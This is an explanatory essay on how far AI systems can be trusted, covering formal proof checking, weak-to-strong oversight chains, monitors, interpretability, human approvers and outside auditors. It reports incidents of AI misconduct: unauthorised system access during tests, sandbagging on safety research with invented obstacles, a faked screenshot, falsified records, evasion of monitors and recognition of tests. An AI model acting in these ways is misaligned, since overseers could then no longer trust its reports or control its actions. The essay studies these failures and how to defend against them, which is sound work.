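Proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq let a person or program search for a proof by any method, but a small part of the assistant, often called its kernel, checks every step against fixed rules of logic. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this makes proofs an ideal task for language models. It doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

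In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* announced the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem. Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, including proofs of 29,500 intermediate theorems. A mathematician doesn't have to read all the code or judge Claude's honesty to know whether the proof is valid.

Littlewood and Rushby's formula also describes this arrangement, with the proof's author as channel A. Even if the author always fails (p_A = 1), the chance of accepting an invalid proof is at most the chance that the checker has a fault. Repeated attempts do no harm if the checker is perfect, but a model that keeps trying until a faulty checker accepts something may hit the fault, even by accident. A small checker is therefore especially important when the author is a machine that can make many attempts quickly.

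### Proofs for 123 libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, announced that they had used this approach on existing software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. A library is a collection of code that other programs use, for example to read an image file.

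The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for faults in programs by fuzzing them, or running them on huge numbers of varied inputs to see if any cause a crash. Each fuzz test calls a particular part of a library, known as its entry point.

Fuzzing can cover only a tiny share of the possibilities. There are about 1.2 × 10²⁴ possible inputs that are exactly ten bytes long, and trying them all at a million per second would take 38 billion years. Anthropic and Theorem instead turned the tests into statements about every input up to a certain size. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the details. For 239 entry points, Claude proved that the program exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. (An assertion is a condition that a programmer writes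 into the code because it should always be true there.)

The work took a few weeks, while the original proof of the seL4 kernel took about 20 person-years. The seL4 proof was harder because it covered everything the kernel should do, while most of these proofs cover only crashes and similar failures. Even so, proofs are now practical for many ordinary programs, and no longer only for a few critical ones.

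*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) describes proofs that would take a person about 17 years to read at one line per second, eight hours a day. Rocq's kernel checked them instead. Some of the libraries had bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, and Claude patched these bugs before completing the proofs.

The guarantee covers only the chosen entry points, not every way of calling a library. It assumes a program that does one thing at a time, has a fixed amount of memory, and runs on a RISC-V processor under Linux. Most servers and personal computers use other kinds of processor, and recompiling a library for one of those produces a different binary, which the proof doesn't cover, although fixes to the source code still help.

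A program can also do the wrong thing without crashing. If the furniture buyer's rule engine skips the account check for invoices in Danish kroner, it sends the money to a stranger and exits normally. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls these faults logic bugs and notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

Stronger proofs can sometimes cover more. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the published standard. This was possible because a detailed standard existed, and most companies have nothing comparable for their payment rules.

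### What remains trusted after a proof

As with seL4, a company that relies on one of these proofs still has to trust the specification, the checker, the hardware and whatever ensures that the program it runs is the one the proof covers. It also has to trust the proof's mathematical description of the processor and operating system.

Developers can avoid having to trust the compiler by proving properties of the compiled code. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof that covers a compiled program on x86, the processor type in most personal computers and servers. Leip argues that this greatly reduces the trusted base, partly because nobody has to assume that the compiler is free of bugs. The proof still depends on an accurate description of the processor, and x86 is considerably harder to describe than RISC-V.

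The specification is often the weakest point. In the bank transfer example, suppose the 40 invoices add up to €400,000. There are 1.1 trillion combinations of invoices but only about 40 million possible totals in whole cents, so an average total would match more than 27,000 combinations. A list with the right sum could easily be the wrong list. Correct addition would show that the listed invoices add up to the transfer, but not that the transfer paid them.

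Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss a more realistic case, in which an Anthropic engineer asked Claude to write a formal description of the company's software for building agents. The exercise led to 16 sets of bug fixes. They welcome this as a way to find bugs, but point out that a checked proof covers only its own model and specification. If the same AI writes the description, the specification and the proof, all three may contain the same misunderstanding of the code, and the checker will still accept the proof. They conclude that the main difficulty has moved from writing proofs to deciding what to prove. They work for a verification company that would benefit if customers agreed, but their argument is sound regardless.

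Littlewood and Rushby had drawn the same distinction for their formula. A program with a valid proof can still be imperfect, because the proof may rest on a flawed specification. A proof is therefore strong evidence for a low p_B, but it doesn't justify setting p_B to zero.

### A 20-line program and nine language models

If a simple rule can decide a question, using a language model instead may make the check worse. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) tested this with monitors that looked for leaks between customers of the same AI service. Each monitor read a short exchange in which a user asked for a personal detail, such as a delivery address, and an assistant gave one. The monitor had to decide whether the detail belonged to that user or to another customer.

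Xu scored the monitors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of leaks they blocked and the share of correct replies they approved. Guessing gives 50%. A monitor that sees only one exchange can't score higher than

½ + ½ × TV,

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how different leaks and correct replies look. If a leaked address looks just like any other address, TV is 0 and even the best possible monitor can only guess. If every leak is of the wrong type, as when the assistant gives a blood group as a delivery address, TV is 1 and a perfect score is possible.

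A 20-line program scored 100% on the second kind of leak by checking whether the reply was on a list of valid values for that field. Nine language models averaged 60.9%, and the best reached 70%.

The seven models' average rose from 58.9% to 83.8% when Xu added one sentence telling them to ask whether the value was of the right kind for the field. In another test, Xu gave six models the user's true stored value. They averaged 68.2% without a rule for comparing it with the reply, and 100% with one. The models could evidently make the comparison but often didn't unless told to.

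Xu also reports a mistake in an earlier version of the experiment. Two language models had judged all 40 test topics to be sound, meaning that nobody could tell a leak from a correct reply by reading it. A simple count showed that the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable cases, so a monitor could have beaten chance by always flagging the larger or later value. Correcting the mistake overturned three of Xu's findings.

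These results don't show that language models are poor monitors in general. The task was artificial, and a short rule could solve it completely. Today's best models are well ahead of the newest ones Xu names, such as Claude Sonnet 4, and might make the comparison without being told to. A single sentence in the prompt also changed the scores so much that a different prompt might have narrowed the gap further.

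The simple program had limits too. It scored 50% in a control test where the leaked value was always one particular entry on the list for the correct field, because it accepted any value on the list. The models did no better. Only someone who knew which entry to look for could have recognised the leaks.

Another test shows why a broader rule doesn't easily solve this. Xu gave monitors a second reply to the same request, produced after changing the other customer's data, so that a difference between the replies might indicate a leak. Monitors that compared only the requested detail caught 99.7% of leaks in that detail, but only 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the reply. When Xu told them to look for any difference, they caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere, but also flagged 75.7% of harmless replies, because the assistant's wording varied from one run to the next.

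A precise rule, applied mechanically, can beat a language model that has to work out for itself what to check, and this is the part of Xu's result that probably generalises. The furniture buyer already benefits from this by having its rule engine compare account numbers instead of asking the monitor whether an account looks right.

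## Whether trust can rest on an AI model itself

Only a person or a model can judge whether a purchase is wise or a research plan is safe. If models become much more capable than people, people may no longer be able to follow their work. One proposal is to have a model that people trust today check a stronger model, which then checks an even stronger one. Another is to accept that people will eventually run out of checks and have to rely on the model's own values.

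### Trust handed from model to model

The chain of models works like a proof by induction:

1. People have good evidence that the first model is trustworthy.
2. A trustworthy model can tell whether the next, somewhat stronger model is trustworthy too.
3. Therefore every model in the chain is trustworthy, however far its abilities exceed ours.

In mathematics the second line would always hold, so the length of the chain wouldn't matter, but with models any handover might go wrong. If each handover is sound with probability 0.95, independently of the others, then ten handovers are all sound with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. To be 95% confident in all ten, developers would need each to be sound with probability 0.995.

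Correlated failures weaken a stack of checks but make a chain of handovers safer. A stack fails only when every layer fails, but one bad handover breaks a chain, so a chain is more likely to hold if bad handovers tend to occur together. For example, if the only doubt is whether the handover method works at all, and there is a 95% chance that it does, then there is a 95% chance that all the handovers in a chain of ten are sound.

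The figure of 0.60 is the chance that nothing goes wrong anywhere. The last model could still be trustworthy after an earlier failure if people keep examining each model themselves. Suppose that, with these checks, a model has a 0.5 probability of being trustworthy even when its predecessor was not. The tenth successor then has a probability of about 0.91 of being trustworthy. Atkinson and Peijnenburg described the same effect for chains of reasons. Here it depends on checks that don't rely on the previous model.

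In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, evhub judged most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. Events in 2026 have made the judgement about current models harder to accept. Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

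Some developers trust a monitor without judging its values because they believe it is too weak to scheme (pursue hidden aims while pretending to cooperate). Their evidence comes from tests of ability. A model that can't solve a three-step problem without writing out its reasoning probably can't form an elaborate plan in secret either. But this evidence doesn't carry over to newer models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Tests of ability also can't rule out a simple bias, such as leniency towards other AI agents, because such a bias requires no planning. And a monitor too weak to scheme may be too weak to understand what a stronger model is doing.

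### How often a weaker model catches a stronger one

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied the handover itself with four games between language models. In each, a guard tries to detect or stop an opponent. The researchers gave every model one rating as a guard and another as an opponent, using the Elo system from chess, in which

P(guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − guard's rating)/400)).

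Equal ratings give the guard an even chance, and an opponent 400 points ahead leaves it one chance in 11. The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, which they took from a public site where people vote on chatbots' answers. From the fitted lines, they estimated how often a chain of guards would succeed against an opponent 400 points above the first guard in general ability:

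| Game | The guard's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers talk and vote to find the one player secretly eliminating them | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the right answer after two models argue for opposite ones | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor spots a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor stops an AI from escaping a fictional company in a role-play | 9.4% |

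The result for Debate is less encouraging than it looks, because a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time.

These figures already assume the best number of handovers. More handovers make each gap smaller, but they also add more chances to fail. For example, suppose the final opponent is 1,000 points above the first guard, and guards have an 800-point advantage over opponents of equal general ability. If one extra point of general ability adds one point to both ratings in the game, the model gives these results:

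| Handovers | Chance that each succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 24% |
| 2 | 85% | 72% |
| 6 | 97% | 86% |
| 10 | 98% | 84% |
| 20 | 99% | 77% |

The intermediate models help here because guarding is much easier than deceiving. Without that advantage, a single step works best. One guard facing an opponent 400 points ahead wins 9.1% of the time, while two guards each facing a 200-point gap both win only 5.8% of the time. The chain therefore needs tasks where checking is easier than cheating, such as writing mathematical proofs that a small program can check.

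In the Debate game, more capable judges did better, while the debaters' ability made little difference. In the Backdoor Code game, opponents gained more from extra ability than guards did, mainly because the more capable ones more often wrote a back door that worked. They were no better at getting a working back door past the guard.

These success rates are poor guides to today's models. The experiments used models such as GPT-4o, which are far behind the best, and the opponents deceived because they were prompted to. Engels and colleagues also ran only single steps and multiplied the results, which assumes the steps are independent. Their calculation is more useful for showing what a developer would need to measure.

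Winning a game against a model also doesn't show that it would check the next model well. It would have to be able to do so, and it would have to try. Some evidence suggests that a capable model may not try. According to SnipVote's *GPT-6 Astra sabotages AI safety efforts* (2026), a machine-written digest of an OpenAI report, GPT-6 Astra completed 40% fewer tasks when they were presented as safety research than when they were presented as capabilities research. It invented obstacles and abandoned solutions that worked, and the monitors reading its reasoning did not raise an alarm. The digest also gives a rate of only 0.25% for silently withholding effort in real use, so the problem may be much rarer outside tests designed to find it. Models in a chain may also share a lineage, and a hidden trait could then pass from one to the next, as Thompson's code passed from compiler to compiler.

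### Judging research that nobody can easily test

If models are to help make their successors safe, they will have to decide which safety research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether they can. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. For each pair, a model has to pick the proposal the researcher preferred.

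Other researchers' scores agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. In August 2026 the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the weakest about 41%. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points, so nearly all the models were indistinguishable from guessing. These included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models on general tests of agents' abilities.

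Some of the models' mistakes had little to do with research. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by as much as 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals had answered the same question.

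TASTE scores a model against researchers' opinions, so a low score doesn't prove bad judgement. Before discussion and filtering, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. A model could in principle disagree with them and be right, but a developer would need some way to find that out before letting the model decide.

Models do much better when an experiment can settle the question. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open research problems and had them design experiments for a separate coding agent to run. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing as the best human expert on each task to reach the same score. The 95% confidence interval for its advantage is 1.15 to 4.37 times, so the size of the lead is uncertain.

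These results suggest that people can hand over research with measurable outcomes sooner than the choice of what to measure. A chain of models needs both, since somebody has to decide what would count as evidence that the next model is safe.

### When the checks run out

Even a perfect chain of checks ends with a model that nothing stronger checks. If that model is powerful enough to cause a disaster and avoid being stopped, safety depends on its values keeping it from causing one. In system design terms, those values become a root of trust.

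Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, sets out what developers would need to achieve:

1. The model follows instructions in situations where it could not successfully go rogue, and developers can tell whether it does.
2. It isn't faking this good behaviour to mislead them.
3. Developers understand how its behaviour carries over to new situations well enough to be justifiably confident about the dangerous ones.
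4. The instructions it receives in those situations forbid going rogue.

Carlsmith regards the first three as deep scientific problems and doubts that the list counts as a plan. The list is useful because it shows where evidence is missing. Developers can't give a model a real chance to take control just to see what it does, because a bad result would be the disaster they wanted to prevent.

Testers can use imitations of real situations. The furniture buyer could give its agent access to a fake bank account and see whether the agent empties it. This works if the agent can't tell that the account is fake, or would act the same way if it could.

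This condition greatly affects how much the company can learn from tests. Suppose the company thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has harmful aims. If a harmful model would give itself away in one test out of 1,000 on average, it would have about a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 tests in a series, so a clean record should lower the company's estimate to about 0.5%. But if a harmful model would recognise every test and behave well in it, the estimate should stay at 10% however many tests the company runs.

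Models sometimes recognise tests, and training can affect how they respond. The newsletter *AI safety at the frontier* describes research in which models scored as safer on benchmarks after training on texts about how evaluations work. An improved score could therefore mean that a model has become safer or only that it has learned what a test looks like.

*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that developers could gain high confidence in a model from its behaviour alone only if they checked every high-risk situation they were worried about. Even thousands of uneventful tests leave open what the model would do in untested situations. Bad behaviour is easier to interpret, because one clear case of a model breaking into a real system shows that it can happen.

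### Reading a model's thoughts

A model's written reasoning can reveal aims that its actions don't. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues recommended monitoring this reasoning, but warned that monitoring would miss some misbehaviour and might not remain possible.

Written reasoning has since become less reliable. Lindsey notes that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less informative to monitors than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. *Pham_Truong_Dat's Shortform* (ptd, 2026) quotes OpenAI's report on the later GPT-6.2 models, which were even harder to monitor in ordinary tests. In some sabotage tests, they also evaded monitors more often than earlier models had when the monitors read only the reasoning. They rarely evaded monitors that saw everything, including actions, so written reasoning is still useful alongside other evidence.

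Researchers can also look at activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. This could help them detect a model that behaves well only during tests, because its activations may show that it recognizes a test even if its output never mentions it.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates a language model's activations into ordinary language. One model turns an activation into a description, and a second reconstructs the activation from the description alone. Both are trained to make the reconstruction close to the original, so the description has to contain much of the same information. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model's activations encoded a belief that it was being evaluated, but its output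 didn't mention this.

This training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful in the way a reader would assume. The two models could pass information to each other through wording that people misread. Both also start as copies of the model they are meant to explain, so a flaw in the original might affect them too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their findings about Opus 4.6 with other methods, which provides stronger evidence than a fluent description does.

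Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, used to aim for a complete account of a model's mechanisms. In December 2026, Lindsey reported that the team had moved towards safety work that could be useful within 18 months. Tools that translate activations into text are now the basis of monitors Anthropic uses in production, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

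Access limits this evidence too. The furniture buyer can read its agent's messages and log its payments, but the provider of a closed model doesn't normally let customers see activations. As the forum post *Rogue AI agents* points out, customers have to trust the provider with that layer. Even investigators with special access may lack activation data. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, searched METR's 91-page report on the Hugging Face incident and found no mention of activations or interpretability. The investigators relied mainly on what the agents had written, some of which the agents had falsified.

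### Asking the model

The easiest way to learn what a model did is to ask it, but its answer may be false, either because it is hiding something or because it is mistaken about itself. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes an attempt to make such answers more accurate.

The researchers added a new role, the observer, to the open model Qwen3.6-27B. The observer answers questions about the assistant, the role that normally talks to users. Both run on the same weights, so the observer can draw on the computations behind the assistant's reply as well as the reply itself. The assistant never sees the questions or the observer's answers.

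Training relied on questions whose answers the researchers could check:

- The observer read a user's message and predicted something about the assistant's reply. The researchers had sampled five real replies, from which Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote questions and answers.
- The researchers secretly told the assistant to adopt a trait, such as talking like a pirate. The observer saw only the conversation and had to explain the assistant's behaviour.
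- In a later stage, the observer estimated how the assistant's behaviour would change if someone edited the message, and received a higher reward the closer its probability was to the true frequency.

Between these steps, further training kept the assistant close to its original behaviour.

The researchers then tested the observer on kinds of misbehaviour it had not trained on, including flattery, lying under pressure and cheating on coding tasks. They scored each method by AUROC, the probability that it gives a random case of misbehaviour a higher score than a random case of good behaviour. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

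| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| The same training, given to the assistant itself | 0.877 |
| General honesty training | 0.864 |
| A stronger outside model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| A model trained to interpret activations | 0.796 |
| Asking the untrained assistant | 0.776 |
| Two larger outside models, trained on the observer's data | 0.684 and 0.647 |

The last row matters most for trust. The larger models had the same training examples but not the assistant's weights, and they did much worse. This suggests that access to the assistant's internal computation helps the observer. The experiment doesn't establish that the observer is reporting the assistant's unspoken thoughts, because it may only have become good at predicting its own model.

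An AUROC of 0.907 is also too low to give assurance. If the scores for good and bad behaviour followed bell curves of equal width, a company would have to flag about 41% of the good cases to catch 95% of the bad ones. The observer's lead also almost disappeared when it had to reason before stating a probability, with a score of 0.823 against 0.822 for a large outside monitor.

The shared weights that help the observer also make it dependent on the assistant it watches. If training gave the assistant harmful aims, the observer might acquire them too. The researchers leave this open, but consider it plausible because training the observer also changed the assistant. After that training, asking the assistant about its conduct worked much better, with the AUROC rising from 0.776 to 0.892.

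The researchers didn't test the observer on models with implanted hidden objectives. That would be a planted test, like the missing money in Rahman's restaurant, so developers would know the right answer and could see whether an observer that shares the model's weights reveals or conceals the objective. They also advise against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, because the assistant could learn to evade the observer.

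Even a good result on implanted objectives would leave the problem that Carlsmith identified unsolved. An observer learns from questions with checkable answers, but nobody can safely check whether the model would seize control if it could. Developers would have to assume that the observer's accuracy on checkable questions carries over to this one.

### What a formal system can prove about itself

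Logicians have proved exact limits on what a formal system can prove about itself. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules that a computer could apply, and it is consistent if it never proves a contradiction. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, states that no consistent formal system capable of a modest amount of arithmetic can prove its own consistency.

Martin Löb's 1955 theorem is more general. Let T be such a system and P any statement it can express. If T proves "if T proves P, then P is true", then T proves P. So unless T can prove P, it cannot prove that its own proofs of P would be correct.

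Gödel's result follows if P is the false statement 0 = 1. If a system T proved its own consistency, it would also prove "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", because it would have proved the "if" part false. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove 0 = 1, so it would be inconsistent.

This creates a difficulty for an imagined program that takes an action only when T proves it safe. Suppose the program is to build a successor that uses T in the same way. To approve the successor in advance, it would have to prove that any action T proves safe really is safe. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this about a particular action only if it already proves that action safe. The program would therefore have to examine the successor's actions one by one, which defeats much of the purpose of building it. A stronger system can often prove that a weaker one is consistent, but in a chain of ever more capable models,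 the weaker model has to establish that the stronger one can be trusted.

For trained models, this is only an analogy. A language model's weights aren't a list of axioms, and the model acts without a proof. Developers also want strong evidence about what a model will probably do, whereas the theorems concern proofs that allow no exceptions. The theorems don't rule out an outsider gathering such evidence, or one model finding another's mistakes.

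An inconsistent formal system of the usual kind can prove every statement, including that it is consistent. So a system's proof of its own consistency would be no reason to believe it is consistent. A deceptive model can likewise give the same assurances as an honest one, so the company learns from them only if it can compare them with evidence the model doesn't control.

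## People and institutions as the last layer

A company that wants evidence outside its model's control usually turns to a person. People often call that person the final check on the AI system, which would make them its root of trust, but whether this is accurate depends on their job. An approver accepts or refuses individual actions, a responder answers alarms, and an administrator decides which safeguards run and who may switch them off.

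The membership test for the trusted computing base places some of these jobs inside the base and others outside it. For vetted accounts, the furniture buyer's approver is outside the base, but an administrator who can switch off the rule engine is inside it, as is anyone who can appoint an administrator. Even if a person approves every large payment, the property the company cares about most may still depend on an employee who never looks at an invoice.

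Many agents work without a person approving their actions. According to *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a summary of a METR report from spring 2026, METR knew of no AI company that strictly required people to oversee its internal agents, although the agents often had permissions like those of employees.

### How well approvers catch bad actions

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion despite contrary evidence, or to stop looking when the machine raises no alarm. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students watch gauges in a simulated cockpit. Some had an automated aid that usually pointed out events needing a response. When the aid missed an event, these students responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid.

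Expertise reduces people's tendency to follow wrong AI suggestions but doesn't remove it. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

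Dangerous requests are also rare, and people tend to overlook rare things. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered pictures. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did.

Anthropic has studied how people approve an agent's actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. To find out how many dangerous commands people would catch, a research vendor ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran. The classifier that approves actions in auto mode assessed the same commands. Anthropic's totals imply these results:

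| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier caught 89%. Adding the testers to the classifier would have caught only six of the 116 commands it missed. At their overall rate, the testers would have caught about 16 of those. They also became less careful over time, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

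The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little at stake. A developer whose own database is at risk may read more carefully. Anthropic also benefits if customers let its agents run for longer, and it advertises that business-plan customers who adopt auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. But the gap between 13.6% and 89% is probably too large for these factors to explain fully.

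The classifier's results depend heavily on which cases it is tested on. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the earlier version caught 83% of only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 70% to 91%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a separate test with 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, in which the classifier missed 81%.

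Anthropic acknowledges that someone who carefully reviews every action may lose protection by switching to the classifier. It still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Answering alarms

A responder has an easier task than an approver because something else has already picked out the suspicious cases. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which ten are dangerous. Anthropic's earlier classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, so it would raise about 40 false alarms, along with about eight true ones. About one in six of the alarms would point to a dangerous action, compared with one in 1,000 of all actions. A person can read 48 alarms attentively, but won't see the one or two dangerous actions that raised no alarm.

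Human oversight also requires someone to be available. Auto mode asks the user how to proceed after its classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. If the agent is running without a user, the software ends the process instead. Safety therefore doesn't depend on someone being available to respond, but it does depend on the classifier blocking enough actions to reach one of these limits.

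A true alarm also needs a responder who understands it and has the authority to act. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders traced an alert to the right evaluation and let it continue.

### Who can switch a safeguard off

Users who change settings as administrators can remove themselves as approvers, so one change can matter more than thousands of approvals. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule allowing shell commands, and Anthropic considered many of these rules equivalent to allowing any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks altogether.

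Auto mode sets aside users' broadest rules while it is on. Users can leave the mode, and a company's administrators can choose the default or disable auto mode for everyone. Anthropic writes most of the instructions the classifier uses to judge actions. A customer who stops approving commands therefore relies more on Anthropic and on their own administrators.

A safeguard can also stop working by accident, as when a faulty setting switched off Anthropic's filters for contractors' chats. The furniture buyer can guard against this by sending a planted invoice through the rule engine every morning and recording every change to the engine's settings. The record has to be kept where the administrator can't edit it.

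### Approving what a model has written

An approver often sees only the agent's description of a case. If the agent writes "goods received, invoice matches order" both for undamaged chairs and for cracked ones, the approver sees identical screens and, however carefully they read, can only guess which chairs are cracked.

The writer may also add something false. One agent in METR's spring report faked a screenshot as proof that it had finished its work.

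Anthropic's classifier sees only the user's requests and the actions Claude proposes. Claude's own messages and the results of its tools are removed so that a plausible excuse from Claude can't influence the classifier. When Anthropic put this material back, the classifier did worse on actions that went beyond what the user wanted. But without it, the classifier sometimes can't distinguish a detail Claude looked up, such as the number of a job to cancel, from one Claude invented.

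Reviewing an agent's proposed actions instead of its account of them doesn't ensure that people catch the dangerous ones. The testers in Anthropic's experiment saw the actual commands and still approved most of the dangerous ones. Users seem to pay more attention to plans written in ordinary language, since they reject 39% of those that Claude presents. They may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so this isn't a detection rate. A plan is also the agent's own text, so approving it helps only if something then keeps the agent to it.

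A conventional program can sometimes turn records into text for people to read. The furniture buyer's broker could display "first payment to this account, three times this supplier's usual amount" above the approval button. That program would then be part of the trusted computing base for any property that depends on the approver. METR argues in an October 2026 post listed in its *Updates* that companies should treat the tools people use to observe agents as security-critical, because AI systems have started to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

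### Dividing authority

A company that doesn't want to rely on one administrator can use separation of duties, so that no one person controls every step of a risky process. For example, one employee adds suppliers, another approves payments, and a third maintains the rule engine. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended the same principle for computers, comparing it to a safe-deposit box that opens only with two keys.

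The arrangement relies on the employees not colluding, and Strulovici's chain of monitors has the same weak point. It also needs accounts that really are separate, because an IT administrator who can reset all three passwords can do all three jobs. An agent that prepares the requests for all three employees would have some influence over every step too.

Another method is to require *k* of *n* people to agree before anyone can weaken a safeguard. Suppose each person has a 5% chance of approving a bad change and a 5% chance of being unreachable when a good one is needed. If these chances are independent, the results are:

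| Approvals needed | Bad change passes | Good change gets stuck |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 of 2 | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.73% | 0.73% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |

The five people in the last row may all read the same explanation of the change. If that explanation misleads all of them for 1% of bad changes, about 1.1% of bad changes pass, nearly ten times as many as the row shows.

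Cryptography can enforce such a rule. In 1979 Adi Shamir published a way to split a secret number into *n* shares so that any *k* of them reveal it. If any two of three shares should be enough, the secret can be the height of a straight line at *x* = 0. For the line *y* = 40 + 7*x*, the three people receive the points (1, 47), (2, 54) and (3, 61). Any two points determine the line and so the secret, 40, but a line through only one of them could have any height at *x* = 0. Real versions replace ordinary arithmetic with arithmetic on remainders after division, so that one share reveals nothing about the secret.

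The company must still trust the machine that reassembles the secret and whoever created the shares, since that person or program knew the secret. It also has to protect the list of people who hold shares. If one manager can replace three of the five holders, that manager's approval is effectively enough.

Stopping an agent should require fewer people than weakening its safeguards. The company can let any one of the five stop the agent immediately but require three to restart it or change its limits. One person can then stop a theft at night without finding two colleagues, though a nervous employee might delay some invoices by stopping the agent unnecessarily.

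### Auditors and the access they need

Everyone on such a list may still work for the same chief executive. An outside auditor is independent of the company but can examine only what the company allows. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not audited GPT-4 or Claude in its early work with AI companies. It had worked under confidentiality agreements, with no right to tell outsiders what it found, and lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation.

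The terms have since improved. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied their most capable internal models, the models' unedited reasoning and other non-public information. The companies could not veto the final report, but they could remove their own confidential information. Any company could also leave unannounced before approving what METR disclosed about it, so readers couldn't rule out that another company had taken part and left.

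METR writes that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. Its need for good relations with the companies influenced the option to leave silently and how hard METR resisted redactions. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR is unpaid, but the companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free.

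In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it would give a METR team access similar to an employee's. It also set out what evaluators need, including expertise and independence from the company they evaluate. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment. Boero (2026) emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. However, EconoTimes notes in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that the company can still require them to remove some sensitive findings.

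METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that the evidence was missing, but readers who accept those conclusions are relying on METR's judgement of material they can't see.

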